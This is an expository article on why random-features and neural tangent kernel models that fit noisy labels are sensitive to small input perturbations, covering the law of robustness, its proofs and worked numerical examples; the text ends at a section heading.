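# Why random-features and tangent-kernel models that fit their training data are sensitive to small perturbations

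## Background: linearized two-layer networks and how their sensitivity is measured

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function's outputs match the labels of a set of examples. When a network matches the labels well on images or other high-dimensional data, someone who knows the network can usually change its output a great deal by changing an input very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change to the input is called an adversarial perturbation, and a model is robust if its output barely changes in response.

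The output of a full neural network depends on its weights in a complicated way, which makes it hard to work out why the network is sensitive to small perturbations. Two simplified models are easier to analyze. A random-features model is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. A tangent-kernel model (or NTK model, for "neural tangent kernel") is the first-order expansion of a network in its weights around their starting values. In both, the output is linear in the weights that training adjusts, though still nonlinear in the input. The trained model therefore has a closed formula that one can differentiate. Several theorems use this formula to show that such models have large input gradients once they fit noisy labels. The size of these gradients depends on the amount of data, the width of the network, the activation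 function and the starting weights.

Throughout, n is the number of training samples, d the number of input dimensions, k the number of hidden neurons and p the number of trainable parameters. Inputs have Euclidean norm 1 unless stated otherwise.

### The network and its two linear versions

A two-layer network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to k.

Each neuron j has a weight vector wⱼ with d entries and a single output weight aⱼ, so a network with k neurons has k(d + 1) weights. The activation function φ is a fixed nonlinear function of one variable, such as tanh or ReLU, φ(t) = max(t, 0). The first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian draws, usually scaled so that wⱼ·x has a variance of about 1.

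Suppose training changes aⱼ by bⱼ and wⱼ by cⱼ. To first order in these changes, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, work out, the network becomes

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σⱼ bⱼ φ(wⱼ·x) + Σⱼ aⱼ (cⱼ·x) φ′(wⱼ·x),

where f₀ is the function the network computed at the start, and aⱼ and wⱼ keep their starting values.

The sum with the bⱼ is the random-features model. Its feature map, the list of numbers that the model combines linearly, is Φ(x) = (φ(w₁·x), …, φ(wₖ·x)), so p = k. A network is linear in its output weights, so training only those weights gives exactly this model at any width.

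The sum with the cⱼ is the tangent-kernel model with only the first layer trainable, which is the form that most of the robustness theorems use. Its feature map is Φ(x) = (φ′(w₁·x)x, …, φ′(wₖ·x)x), with k blocks of d numbers each, so p = kd. With d = 1000 and k = 500, the random-features model has 500 parameters and the tangent-kernel model has 500,000. The difference matters because, by a theorem called the law of robustness, a model needs about nd parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly.

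A network behaves like its linearization, f₀ included, when its weights move very little during training. This is called the lazy regime, and a rough calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose the network's sum has a factor 1/√k in front, the output weights are plus or minus 1, and every first-layer weight vector moves a distance s in a helpful direction. Each of the k neurons then changes the output by about s/√k, for a total change of about s√k. To change the output by 1, each neuron needs to move only about 1/√k, so for large k the features φ′(wⱼ·x) barely change. With a factor 1/k instead of 1/√k, each neuron has to move a distance of order 1, and the features change during training. In this rich regime, the first layer learns features of the data.

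Large width is not the only thing that can make training lazy. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) gave a criterion for any smooth model under squared loss. It multiplies the distance between the starting output and the target by the size of the model's second derivative in the weights, then divides by the square of the size of its first derivative. Training is lazy if the result is far below 1. Multiplying the model's output by a factor α divides this quantity by α, provided the starting output stays bounded, so even a small network becomes lazy when α is large. For a model that starts at zero output, Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and that the trained function differs from its linearized counterpart by the same order.

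The statement that "the weights barely move" applies to single neurons, and it is easy to read too much into it. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 10,000 or 30,000 neurons on a text dataset and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. The largest change in any one neuron averaged about 0.10 at the smaller width and 0.14 at the larger, while the whole layer, taken as one vector, moved by 4.9 and 10.6. They conclude that dividing networks into lazy and feature-learning is too simple. For questions about sensitivity, the useful test is whether the network computes the same function as its linearization.

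### Kernels and the solution that gradient descent reaches

A kernel is a function of two inputs that scores how similar they are. Any feature map gives one: K(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). For the tangent-kernel model,

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) Σⱼ φ′(wⱼ·x) φ′(wⱼ·x′).

With ReLU, φ′ is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so this kernel is the inner product of the inputs times the number of neurons active on both. As the width grows, the fraction of neurons active on both inputs approaches 1/2 − ϑ/2π, where ϑ is the angle between them. This fraction is 1/2 for identical inputs and 1/4 for perpendicular ones. In the limit, the random draw of the weights no longer matters, and one can study the "infinite-width" model through its kernel alone.

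Let Φ be the n × p matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the n training inputs, and let b be the vector of all p weight changes. Let r be the vector of residual labels rᵢ = yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ), where f₀ is the starting function. The model interpolates, meaning it fits every training label exactly, when Φb = r. With more parameters than samples, this linear system typically has infinitely many solutions, and the training method determines which one is reached.

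Gradient descent on the squared error starts at b = 0. The error on sample i has a gradient proportional to Φ(xᵢ), so every step adds some combination of the rows of Φ, and b always has the form Φᵀc for some vector c of n numbers. Substituting this into the system gives ΦΦᵀc = r. The matrix ΦΦᵀ is the kernel matrix K, with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ). If it is invertible, then c = K⁻¹r, and the trained weights are

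θ = θ₀ + ΦᵀK⁻¹r,

that is, starting weights plus features times inverse kernel matrix times residual labels. No other solution lies closer to the starting point. Any other one differs from b by a vector v with Φv = 0; such a v is perpendicular to b = Φᵀc, so adding it can only lengthen the change. This is the minimum-norm interpolator. Its squared norm is rᵀK⁻¹r. (If the two layers train with different step sizes, Misiakiewicz and Montanari note, gradient descent still finds the nearest solution, but in a distance that weights the layers differently.)

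The inverse can make the weight vector large. For two training samples with labels +1 and −1, whose feature vectors have length 1 and inner product ρ, the formula gives a squared norm of 2/(1 − ρ). The norm is about 1.4 when the feature vectors are perpendicular, but 10 when ρ = 0.98, because the model must then produce opposite outputs from nearly identical feature vectors.

The trained model's prediction at a test point z is f(z) = f₀(z) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(z, xᵢ), and differentiating in z gives

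∇f(z) = ∇f₀(z) + ∇Φ(z)ᵀ Φᵀ K⁻¹ r.

Nearly everything known about the sensitivity of these models comes from estimating the right-hand side. In the random-features model, when the output weights start at zero, the gradient is Σⱼ bⱼ φ′(wⱼ·z) wⱼ, a combination of the random weight vectors.

The term ∇f₀(z) has nothing to do with the data, and training in the lazy regime does not remove it. A random-features model eliminates it by setting the initial output weights to zero. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) eliminates it from the tangent-kernel model by using 2k neurons in pairs. Both neurons in a pair start with the same first-layer weights, but one has output weight +1 and the other −1, so the initial function is exactly zero. The model therefore has 2kd parameters rather than kd.

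According to the approximation theorems that Misiakiewicz and Montanari summarize, a lazily trained network and its linearization give nearly the same output at a typical test point. But two functions can have nearly equal values and different slopes, so a gradient bound for the linear model needs further argument before it applies to the network.

### Three measures of non-robustness

Take a test point z and a perturbation Δ. To first order,

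f(z + Δ) − f(z) ≈ ∇f(z)·Δ.

Among all perturbations of a given length, the one parallel to the gradient changes the output most, by ‖∇f(z)‖·‖Δ‖. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction changes it much less, because a random unit vector in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction. With d = 1000, the effect is about 32 times smaller. Stability under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand adversarial perturbations.

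Bombari and colleagues define the sensitivity of a model f at an input z as the input norm times the gradient norm, ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖. They let an attacker change the input by at most a fraction δ of its length, which changes the output by at most δ times the sensitivity, to first order. With a sensitivity of 100, a 1% change in the input can move the output by 1, the size of a typical label. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as n and d grow.

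The mean-square gradient is the expectation of ‖∇f(x)‖² under the data distribution. Multiplying it by the squared length of the perturbation gives the average squared change in output when an attacker picks the direction that changes the output most at each point. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) uses its square root, the Sobolev seminorm. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) uses the same quantity for Gaussian inputs and justifies it as a first-order approximation of the adversarial risk, the expected loss when an attacker perturbs each input in the worst way.

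The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) uses it to measure sensitivity. It bounds the effect of a perturbation without any first-order approximation, since a perturbation of any length, at any input, changes the output by at most the Lipschitz constant times that length.

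For inputs of norm 1, the sensitivity at z is the gradient norm at z, and the Sobolev seminorm is the root mean square of this sensitivity over test points. Neither can exceed the Lipschitz constant over the whole space. (Dohmatob first projects the gradient onto the sphere, discarding the one direction that changes the input's length; the Lipschitz constant over the sphere bounds what remains.) So a lower bound on the Sobolev seminorm is also a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is also an upper bound on the other two. If the sensitivity is at least s at nearly every test point, the seminorm is nearly s or larger. But a large seminorm doesn't imply high sensitivity at most test points, because a few points with huge gradients can produce a large average.

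Each measure has a blind spot. Dohmatob objects to the Lipschitz constant that a large value is uninformative: a function can be flat almost everywhere and have an enormous slope in some tiny region that the data never visit. The mean-square gradient errs in the opposite direction, and here the example is worth spelling out. Bubeck and colleagues fit n random labels with n ReLU neurons, each of which is active only in a small cap around its own training point:

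f(x) = Σᵢ 10 yᵢ max(xᵢ·x − 0.9, 0).

The function has a slope of about 10 inside each cap and is zero everywhere else. In 1000 dimensions, the caps for a few hundred samples together cover less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ of the sphere, so the mean-square gradient is effectively zero even though the function fits every noisy label. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, point out that an interpolating function can have an exponentially small mean-square gradient, which is why they insist on the Lipschitz constant. Any theorem that guarantees a large mean-square gradient must therefore use the form of the model as well as its fit to the data. Random-features and tangent-kernel models have a suitable form, because the cap construction needs each neuron to point at its own training sample and random weights do not.

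Sensitivity describes the effect of an infinitesimal step from one point. Neither it nor the mean-square gradient measures how far the linear approximation holds. A fine ripple can make a function's slope steep while changing its output only slightly. At the top of a narrow peak, the gradient is zero, but a short step in any direction changes the output a lot.

### Inputs of norm 1 and norm √d

Papers use inputs of different norms. Bubeck and colleagues and Dohmatob use norm 1. Bombari and colleagues use norm √d, because an image with d pixels in a fixed range of brightness has a norm of that order. The Gaussian inputs in Dohmatob and Bietti's paper also have norm about √d.

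To convert a model f on inputs of norm 1 to the same model on inputs of norm √d, let g(x) = f(x/√d). By the chain rule, the gradient of g is smaller than that of f by a factor of √d. The Lipschitz constant and the Sobolev seminorm therefore shrink by a factor of √d, and the mean-square gradient shrinks by a factor of d. The sensitivity does not change, because the longer input offsets the smaller gradient. For g to be the same network, the first-layer weights must also be rescaled, so that entries of variance 1 for inputs of norm 1 become entries of variance 1/d for inputs of norm √d.

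Forgetting the conversion can make a sensitive model look robust. A gradient of √n on inputs of norm 1 becomes √(n/d) on inputs of norm √d. When the number of samples n equals the dimension d, the second gradient is only 1, but the sensitivity is still √n.

### Noise floor and memorization

The theorems concern models that fit noise, so they require a threshold between fitting the pattern and fitting the noise. If labels are partly random given the input, no predictor can be perfect. Under squared error, the best predictor outputs the average label at each input, and its remaining error is the conditional variance of the label averaged over inputs, E Var(y | x). This error is called the noise floor, or the Bayes risk in statistics.

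If the labels are fair coin flips between +1 and −1, the best prediction is 0 everywhere, and the floor (the lowest achievable expected squared error) is 1. If the label is a deterministic ±1 function of the input, flipped 10% of the time, the floor is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the label is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise of variance ζ², the floor is ζ².

With many samples, the best predictor's training error is also close to the floor, because the average of its squared errors is close to the expected value. A model whose training error is below the floor by a constant amount has fit the particular random draws in its training set. This is memorization, and interpolation is the extreme case, where the training error is zero. Dohmatob uses the convention that a model memorizes once its training error is at most half the floor. Bubeck and Sellke keep the gap as a variable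 ε in their bound, as does Shmalo (2026) in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, the latest extension of the law of robustness.

Noise matters here because without it the labels could follow some smooth function exactly. A model could then fit them all by learning that function, so no theorem could guarantee that its gradient is large. Bubeck and Sellke make the same point about their own noise assumption, though they suspect that versions of the law hold without noise once one accounts for the training algorithm.

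### A linear model with 400 samples

The simplest feature map is Φ(x) = x, which gives the model f(x) = w·x with p = d. If the rows of X are the training inputs, the kernel matrix is XXᵀ and the minimum-norm interpolator has weights w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The gradient of f is w at every point, so for inputs of norm 1 the sensitivity, Sobolev seminorm and Lipschitz constant all equal ‖w‖, up to the negligible effect of Dohmatob's projection.

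Let d = 1000 and n = 400, with random Gaussian inputs of norm about 1 and coin-flip labels of plus or minus 1. The label vector y has length √400 = 20. Mix the 400 equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ by a rotation that turns y into the vector (20, 0, …, 0). Rotating a set of independent Gaussian vectors among themselves gives another set with the same distribution, so the problem is now to find the shortest w that is perpendicular to 399 random vectors and has inner product 20 with one more. That w must point along whatever remains of the last vector after removing its components along the other 399. Of its 1000 dimensions 601 are left, so the remainder has length about √(601/1000) ≈ 0.775, and

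‖w‖ ≈ 20 / 0.775 ≈ 25.8.

The sensitivity varies by only about 3% with the random draw of the inputs. A perturbation of length 1/25.8 ≈ 0.04 in the direction of w changes the output by 1, and one of length 0.08 turns a prediction of +1 into −1. The inputs have length 1, and two training inputs are typically 1.4 apart. A perturbation of length 0.04 in a random direction changes the output by about 0.03. If the inputs are scaled to norm √d ≈ 32, the same model has a weight vector of norm 0.82, and a perturbation in the direction of w must have length 1.2 to change the output by 1. The sensitivity is still 25.8.

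Fitting the noise does not improve predictions on new inputs. At a new input, the prediction w·x is a random number of typical size 25.8/√1000 ≈ 0.82, unrelated to the label, so the expected squared error is 1 + 0.67 = 1.67, compared with 1 for predicting 0 everywhere.

For general n and d the same argument gives ‖w‖ ≈ √n · √(d/(d − n + 1)). When n is well below d the second factor is close to 1, and the norm grows like √n. Geometrically, a few random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so w is close to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, a sum of n nearly perpendicular unit vectors, and by Pythagoras its length is about √n. Every additional noisy label adds a new direction to the weight vector. Closer to n = d the samples crowd each other and the norm climbs much faster, as the values for d = 1000 show:

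| Samples n | √n | Norm of w | Perturbation that moves the output by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.095 |
| 400 | 20 | 25.8 | 0.039 |
| 900 | 30 | 94 | 0.011 |

Bubeck and colleagues prove that this norm is at most √(2n) when n is at most a small enough fraction of d. Dohmatob shows that, with high probability, every linear model that memorizes, even one that does not fit its training data perfectly, has a gradient of at least the order of √n times the gap between the noise floor and its training error.

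A nonlinear function can fit the same data without being so steep. With high probability, all pairs of training inputs are at least 1 apart, and labels differ by at most 2, so some function with Lipschitz constant at most 2 passes through all 400 labels.

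## What the number of parameters requires and allows

The linear model in the example above cannot represent the smoother function that fits the same 400 labels. In high dimension, fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. In 2020 Bubeck and colleagues conjectured how many more a two-layer network needs. Take n random inputs on the sphere with coin-flip labels of +1 and −1. According to the conjecture, with high probability every two-layer network with k neurons that fits these labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least

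c √(n/k),

where c is a constant. The conjecture covers any Lipschitz activation and weights of any size.

Fitting n samples takes only about n/d neurons, because each neuron has about d weights to adjust. A network that small would have a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Bringing the bound down to order 1 takes about n neurons, one per sample, so the smooth network must be d times larger. Bubeck and colleagues also conjectured that for every width k in between, some network fits the data with a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/k). They proved the lower bound only in special cases, such as n close to d.

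A year later Bubeck and Sellke proved a universal version, which covers almost any class of models with p adjustable parameters. Let the labels lie between −1 and 1 with noise floor σ². With high probability, every function in the class whose training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has p ≈ kd, which turns this into √(n/k). The theorem applies to deep networks too, and it counts a weight that several connections share only once. Compressing a large network into a small one does not evade it: if only s of the p weights are nonzero, s replaces p, with an extra factor of log p.

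### An example with 60,000 samples

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels. The bound √(nd/p) applies to random inputs and coin-flip labels with the same n and d. A two-layer network with 600 neurons has p = 600 × 784 ≈ 470,000 first-layer weights, so the bound is √100 = 10. With 60,000 neurons, or about 47 million weights, it is 1. With about 77 neurons, just enough to fit the labels, it is 28.

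The same figures hold for a tangent-kernel model with the same number of neurons. A random-features model has only one parameter per neuron, so it needs 60,000 neurons to fit every label. The bound is then 28, and it doesn't fall to 1 until the model has 47 million neurons.

These figures leave out the constants, which matter a lot at this size. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants. For Gaussian inputs and 600 neurons, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below 0.01. This is much weaker than the bound of 1.4 that follows from two samples with opposite labels at a distance of 1.4. The theorem establishes how the Lipschitz constant must scale with n, d and p, and the figure of 10 is a guide to that scaling.

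Bubeck and Sellke compared the scaling with experiments in which Madry and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to resist perturbations of MNIST images. Accuracy on perturbed test images jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. Both sizes are far below nd, which is about 47 million if d is the number of pixels. The numbers agree better if d is the effective dimension of the images, which fill only a small part of the space of all pixel values. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives an nd between about 1 and 10 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. MNIST labels contain little noise, and the experiments measured test accuracy, not Lipschitz constants.

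### How the proof works

Each label is a sum yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g is the best possible predictor and zᵢ is the noise. The proof has four steps.

**Fitting below the floor means matching the noise.** Expanding the square gives

average of (f − y)² = average of z² − 2 · average of z(f − g) + average of (f − g)².

The average of z² is close to σ², and the last term is never negative, so if the training error is σ² − ε, the average of z(f − g) must be at least about ε/2. The noise has mean zero at every input, so the average of zg is close to zero. The average product of f and the noise must therefore be at least about ε/2.

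**A smooth function is nearly constant in high dimension.** The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry: for every function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t > 0,

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / 2cL²),

where c is now a constant of the input distribution. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on the sphere both satisfy it, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. The values of f typically deviate from their mean by only about L/√d. With L = 1 and d = 784, that is about 0.036.

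If a function f is fixed before the data are drawn, its mean contributes almost nothing to the product with the noise, because the noise averages out. Its deviations from the mean contribute an average of n independent terms, each of size about σL/√d, so this average is typically about σL/√(nd). The probability that it reaches ε/2 is small, about exp(−a ε²nd/σ²L²) for some constant a.

**A small class probably contains no function that both fits the data and has a small Lipschitz constant.** If the class contains N functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times the probability for one. That probability is tiny unless log N is at least about ε²nd/(σ²L²). Solving for L gives a Lipschitz constant of at least order (ε/σ)√(nd/log N).

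**A grid reduces the class to a finite one.** A model with real-valued weights can represent infinitely many functions, but many of them are almost identical. Suppose the weights lie in a region of diameter W, and moving them by a distance s changes the output by at most Js at any input. Then a grid of (1 + 60WJ/ε)ᵖ points is enough for every function in the class to be within ε/8 of a function on the grid. With N as the number of grid points, log N is at most p log(1 + 60WJ/ε), and the law follows.

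### Why the weights must have bounded size

The count depends on the diameter W only through its logarithm, so weights that grow like a power of n and d have little effect on it. Astronomically large weights make the count too large to be useful, because a single weight with enough digits can index an enormous list of functions.

Bubeck and Sellke turned this into a three-layer network that violates the law of robustness. They divide the sphere into 2ᵈ cells by the signs of the coordinates, leaving out thin slabs at the boundaries. If n is at most 2ᵈ/100, typically at least three quarters of the random samples are alone in their cells. There are 2^(2ᵈ) ways to assign +1 or −1 to the cells, and each assignment extends to a function on the whole sphere with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2). By a classical theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, each of these functions can be written as a two-layer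 network. A third layer selects one of them using a single adjustable number a, which ranges up to 2^(2ᵈ).

With high probability, some value of a fits at least three quarters of the random labels. The class has one parameter, so √(nd/p) would be √(nd), which grows exponentially in d when n is near 2ᵈ/100. The actual Lipschitz constant is only of order d^(3/2). The counting argument still holds, since log W is about 2ᵈ and therefore larger than n, but p does not measure the size of this class. The activation function in this construction is too complicated for Bubeck and Sellke to write down, and they leave open whether ReLU networks allow anything similar.

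### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The 2020 conjecture puts no limit on the weights, so the universal law does not settle it. In July 2026 Shmalo proved it, up to one logarithm, for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. For ReLU, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order

ε √(n / (k log(knd/ε))).

A grid over the weights is difficult to use because very different weights can produce the same function. For example, two identical neurons with output weights of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000 cancel exactly, but the grid would still have to extend to weights that large. Shmalo's grid covers the functions instead.

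A ReLU neuron is zero on one side of a hyperplane and has a constant slope on the other, so its graph has a kink along the hyperplane. Merging all neurons that share a hyperplane puts the network in the form

f(x) = v·x + c + Σⱼ αⱼ max(uⱼ·x − tⱼ, 0),

with unit vectors uⱼ and distinct hyperplanes. The cancelling pair disappears in the merger.

Some point on hyperplane j lies on no other hyperplane, because two distinct hyperplanes meet, if at all, in a set of lower dimension, and finitely many such sets cannot cover hyperplane j. Near this point, only neuron j has a kink. Along the line through the point in the direction uⱼ, the slope of f changes at the point from some value β to β + αⱼ. If f has Lipschitz constant L, both slopes lie between −L and L, so |αⱼ| ≤ 2L.

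Kinks on distinct hyperplanes therefore cannot cancel everywhere, however close they are. Two nearly parallel kinks with coefficients 10,000 and −10,000 almost cancel on the far side of both, but the gradient is still about 10,000 in the thin strip between them. On the sphere, the bound on αⱼ gains a factor that depends on tⱼ, and the argument needs d ≥ 3. A hyperplane meets a circle only at isolated points, and Shmalo gives a four-neuron example on the circle with large kinks and a small Lipschitz constant.

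A bound on the Lipschitz constant thus bounds every coefficient and, with a little more work, also bounds the affine part v·x + c. The grid is finite, and the logarithm of its size is about kd times a logarithmic factor. The rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke. Only distinct kinks count, so adding redundant neurons does not relax the bound.

This argument fails for smooth activations, which have no kinks. For example, two neurons φ(u·x + η) and φ(u·x) with output weights 1/η and −1/η have a sum that approaches the well-behaved function φ′(u·x) as η shrinks, while the weights grow without limit. For general Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proves the conjecture for a single neuron when n exceeds d by a logarithmic factor, and for two or three neurons under further conditions on n and d. The conjecture remains open in general for wider networks with smooth activations and arbitrary weights,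 as does the bound without the logarithm for ReLU. The universal law already covers tanh networks with weights of ordinary size.

### Other data and other outputs

The factor d in √(nd/p) comes from isoperimetry. Peter recounts that Wu, Huang and Zhang proved only √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded data, along with a bound of order n^(1/d) that does not involve p. With 60,000 samples in 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.01.

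Log-concave data, whose density has a concave logarithm, lie in between. They include inputs with independent Laplace coordinates, whose tails fall off like exp(−|t|), more slowly than a Gaussian's. Smooth functions of such inputs still concentrate, but large deviations are more common. Bubeck and Sellke remarked that their argument gives only n√d/p for these data. In November 2026 Peter recovered the full √(nd/p) under the condition that Q ≤ 61n, where Q is essentially log N, the number of parameters times a logarithm. An average of n terms with exponential tails behaves like a Gaussian only up to a certain level of rarity, and when Q is much larger than n, the count over the class involves rarer events.

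When d exceeds 61, the condition excludes models with nd parameters, the size at which the original law predicts that smooth fitting becomes possible. For models that don't meet the condition, Peter proves a weaker bound of order ε√d · n/Q, which falls to order 1 at roughly n√d parameters. He also constructs an artificial class of functions on Laplace data, with Q more than 2²⁸ times n, for which this bound has the right order. For general log-concave data, his bounds are weaker by a further factor of √(log d). In October 2026, Bizeul and colleagues announced a proof of the KLS conjecture, a statement about concentration for log-concave distributions, which removes that factor.

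Classifiers need a different measure of smoothness. A function that outputs only +1 or −1 jumps at its decision boundary, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. The constant of an underlying score is no substitute, because multiplying the score by 10 changes its slope but not a single prediction. In place of the Lipschitz constant, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their first theorem concerns a finite class of classifiers, with the logarithm of its size in the role of p. Under isoperimetry and mild regularity conditions, any classifier whose training error is ε below the lowest true error in the class has an average distance of at most order

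(1/ε) √(p/(nd)),

or of order 1/√d if that is larger. With p near n, inputs lie on average within about 1/√d of the boundary, and an average distance of order 1 again requires about nd parameters. For classifiers with continuous parameters they prove a similar bound on the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant.

They also trained fully connected networks of widths 128 to 2048 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, until training accuracy reached 99%. The average distance to the boundary, which they estimated with adversarial attacks, grew with width and then leveled off. This growth agrees with the direction of the theorem but hardly tests its rate, since the noise in CIFAR-10 labels is unknown and the networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

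### Smooth interpolating functions

For general classes of functions, Bubeck and Sellke show that a model with enough parameters can fit the data smoothly, using a simple construction that matches their lower bound. It places a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each sample xᵢ. The samples are at least 1 apart, so the bumps need not be steep, and the function has a bounded Lipschitz constant. Specifying the function takes the n(d + 1) numbers in the training set. With fewer parameters, the construction first projects the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This shrinks the distances between samples by a factor of about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be narrower, and the Lipschitz constant rises to order √(nd/p).

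These functions are not two-layer networks, but at widths near n a ReLU network can do much the same. Shmalo gives each sample two neurons, which together compute

4yᵢ [max(xᵢ·x − 3/4, 0) − max(xᵢ·x − 1, 0)].

This equals yᵢ at xᵢ and is zero wherever xᵢ·x is below 3/4. If no two samples have an inner product larger than 1/8 in absolute value, the regions where different pairs are active do not overlap. The whole network, of width 2n, then fits all labels with a Lipschitz constant below 5, for any number of samples. The condition on inner products holds with high probability when d is at least a large enough multiple of log n.

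That multiple is not small. Among 60,000 random inputs in 784 dimensions, hundreds of thousands of pairs have inner products above 1/8, and the largest inner product is around 0.2. The narrower caps of the earlier ReLU example, which begin at an inner product of 0.9, stay disjoint here, so 60,000 neurons fit all 60,000 labels with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10.

Between n/d and n neurons, the best general construction does not match the conjectured Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and colleagues divide the samples into k groups of n/k samples that share a label, and assign one neuron to each group. The neuron's weight vector w is the shortest one with w·x = 1 on its group. On every other sample w·x is small, so the neuron 2 max(w·x − 1/2, 0) outputs 1 on its own group and 0 elsewhere. They estimate that the network's Lipschitz constant is of order (n/k) log d, rather than the conjectured √(n/k),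 because some inputs may activate many neurons at once. It is still unknown whether two-layer ReLU networks can reach √(n/k) over the whole range.

### Robustness only near the training samples

A small Lipschitz constant limits the slope everywhere. A weaker requirement is that the network output the correct label throughout a ball around each training sample, with no restriction between the balls. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how many parameters a ReLU network of any depth needs to meet this weaker requirement in the worst case over all datasets. They express the radius of the balls as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between samples with different labels, so the closest such balls would touch at ρ = 1.

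The table gives the number of parameters proved sufficient, leaving out constants, logarithms and an additional term d for the input connections. The last column converts ρ into a radius for the 60,000 random inputs, where half the smallest distance is about 0.6.

| Fraction ρ | Sufficient parameters | Radius in the example |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | up to 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| up to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | up to 0.004 |
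| up to 1 | n d² ρ⁴ | up to 0.6 |

In the middle row, the network may err on an arbitrarily small part of each ball. The first row equals the number of parameters needed in the worst case just to fit the data, so robustness at that radius requires no additional parameters. Only deep networks with very precise weights achieve √n, because storing n labels in √n weights takes about √n bits per weight. These results are consistent with the law of robustness, because such a network can be extremely steep between the balls.

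Larger balls require a wide first layer. Kim and colleagues prove this with a dataset that labels the d coordinate vectors 1 and the origin 2. If the first layer has m < d neurons, its output doesn't change when the input moves along a certain subspace of dimension at least d − m. Some coordinate vector lies within √(m/d) of this subspace. If ρ is larger than √(m/d), the ball around that vector contains a point with the same first-layer output as some point in the ball around the origin, although the two balls have different labels. So m must be at least ρ²d, and the network has at least ρ²d² parameters. Their construction for large ρ has nearly this width. It projects the data onto about ρ²d dimensions, just enough to keep the balls apart.

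The total number of parameters is much less certain. For n = 60,000, d = 784 and ρ = 0.7, the lower bound is about 300,000 and the upper bound is about 9 billion, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Which interpolating function training finds

Fitting noise smoothly does not make a model accurate under attack on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) bounds the squared error when an attacker can move each input by up to r. On new inputs this error is at least the noise floor σ², because the attacker can leave the input alone. On the training set it is at most (√E + Lr)², where E is the ordinary training error and L is the model's Lipschitz constant. With coin-flip labels, a perfect fit, L = 5 and r = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.25 on the training set and at least 1 on new inputs.

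A more basic limit of the law of robustness is that it gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit. A class of models large enough to contain a smooth interpolating function also contains steep ones. If a model is linear in its weights, adding any multiple of a weight change v with Φv = 0 preserves its fit to every training label but can make its slope at other inputs arbitrarily large.

Experiments with fully trained two-layer networks point in different directions. Bubeck and colleagues fitted random labels with the Adam optimizer and recorded the largest gradient over a set of random inputs. With k = n neurons it stayed roughly constant as the dimension grew, and with k = 10n/d it grew roughly in proportion to √d, both in line with the conjectured tradeoff. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 samples in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favors small Lipschitz constants, until they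 fitted well below the noise floor:

| Neurons | √(n/k) | Largest gradient found |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.83 | 5.52 |
| 96 | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| 384 | 0.71 | 4.75 |

Increasing the width sixteenfold divided √(n/k) by four but lowered the measured gradient by only 14%. The optimizer may have missed smoother solutions, because the penalty controls only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and Shmalo did not train to the true minimum.

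In the linearized models, gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm interpolator, whose gradient has a formula. Bombari and colleagues used this formula to show that random-features models stay sensitive however many neurons they have, whereas tangent-kernel models with even activations become robust at about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

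## Memorizing noise with a kernel: the square-root-of-n bound

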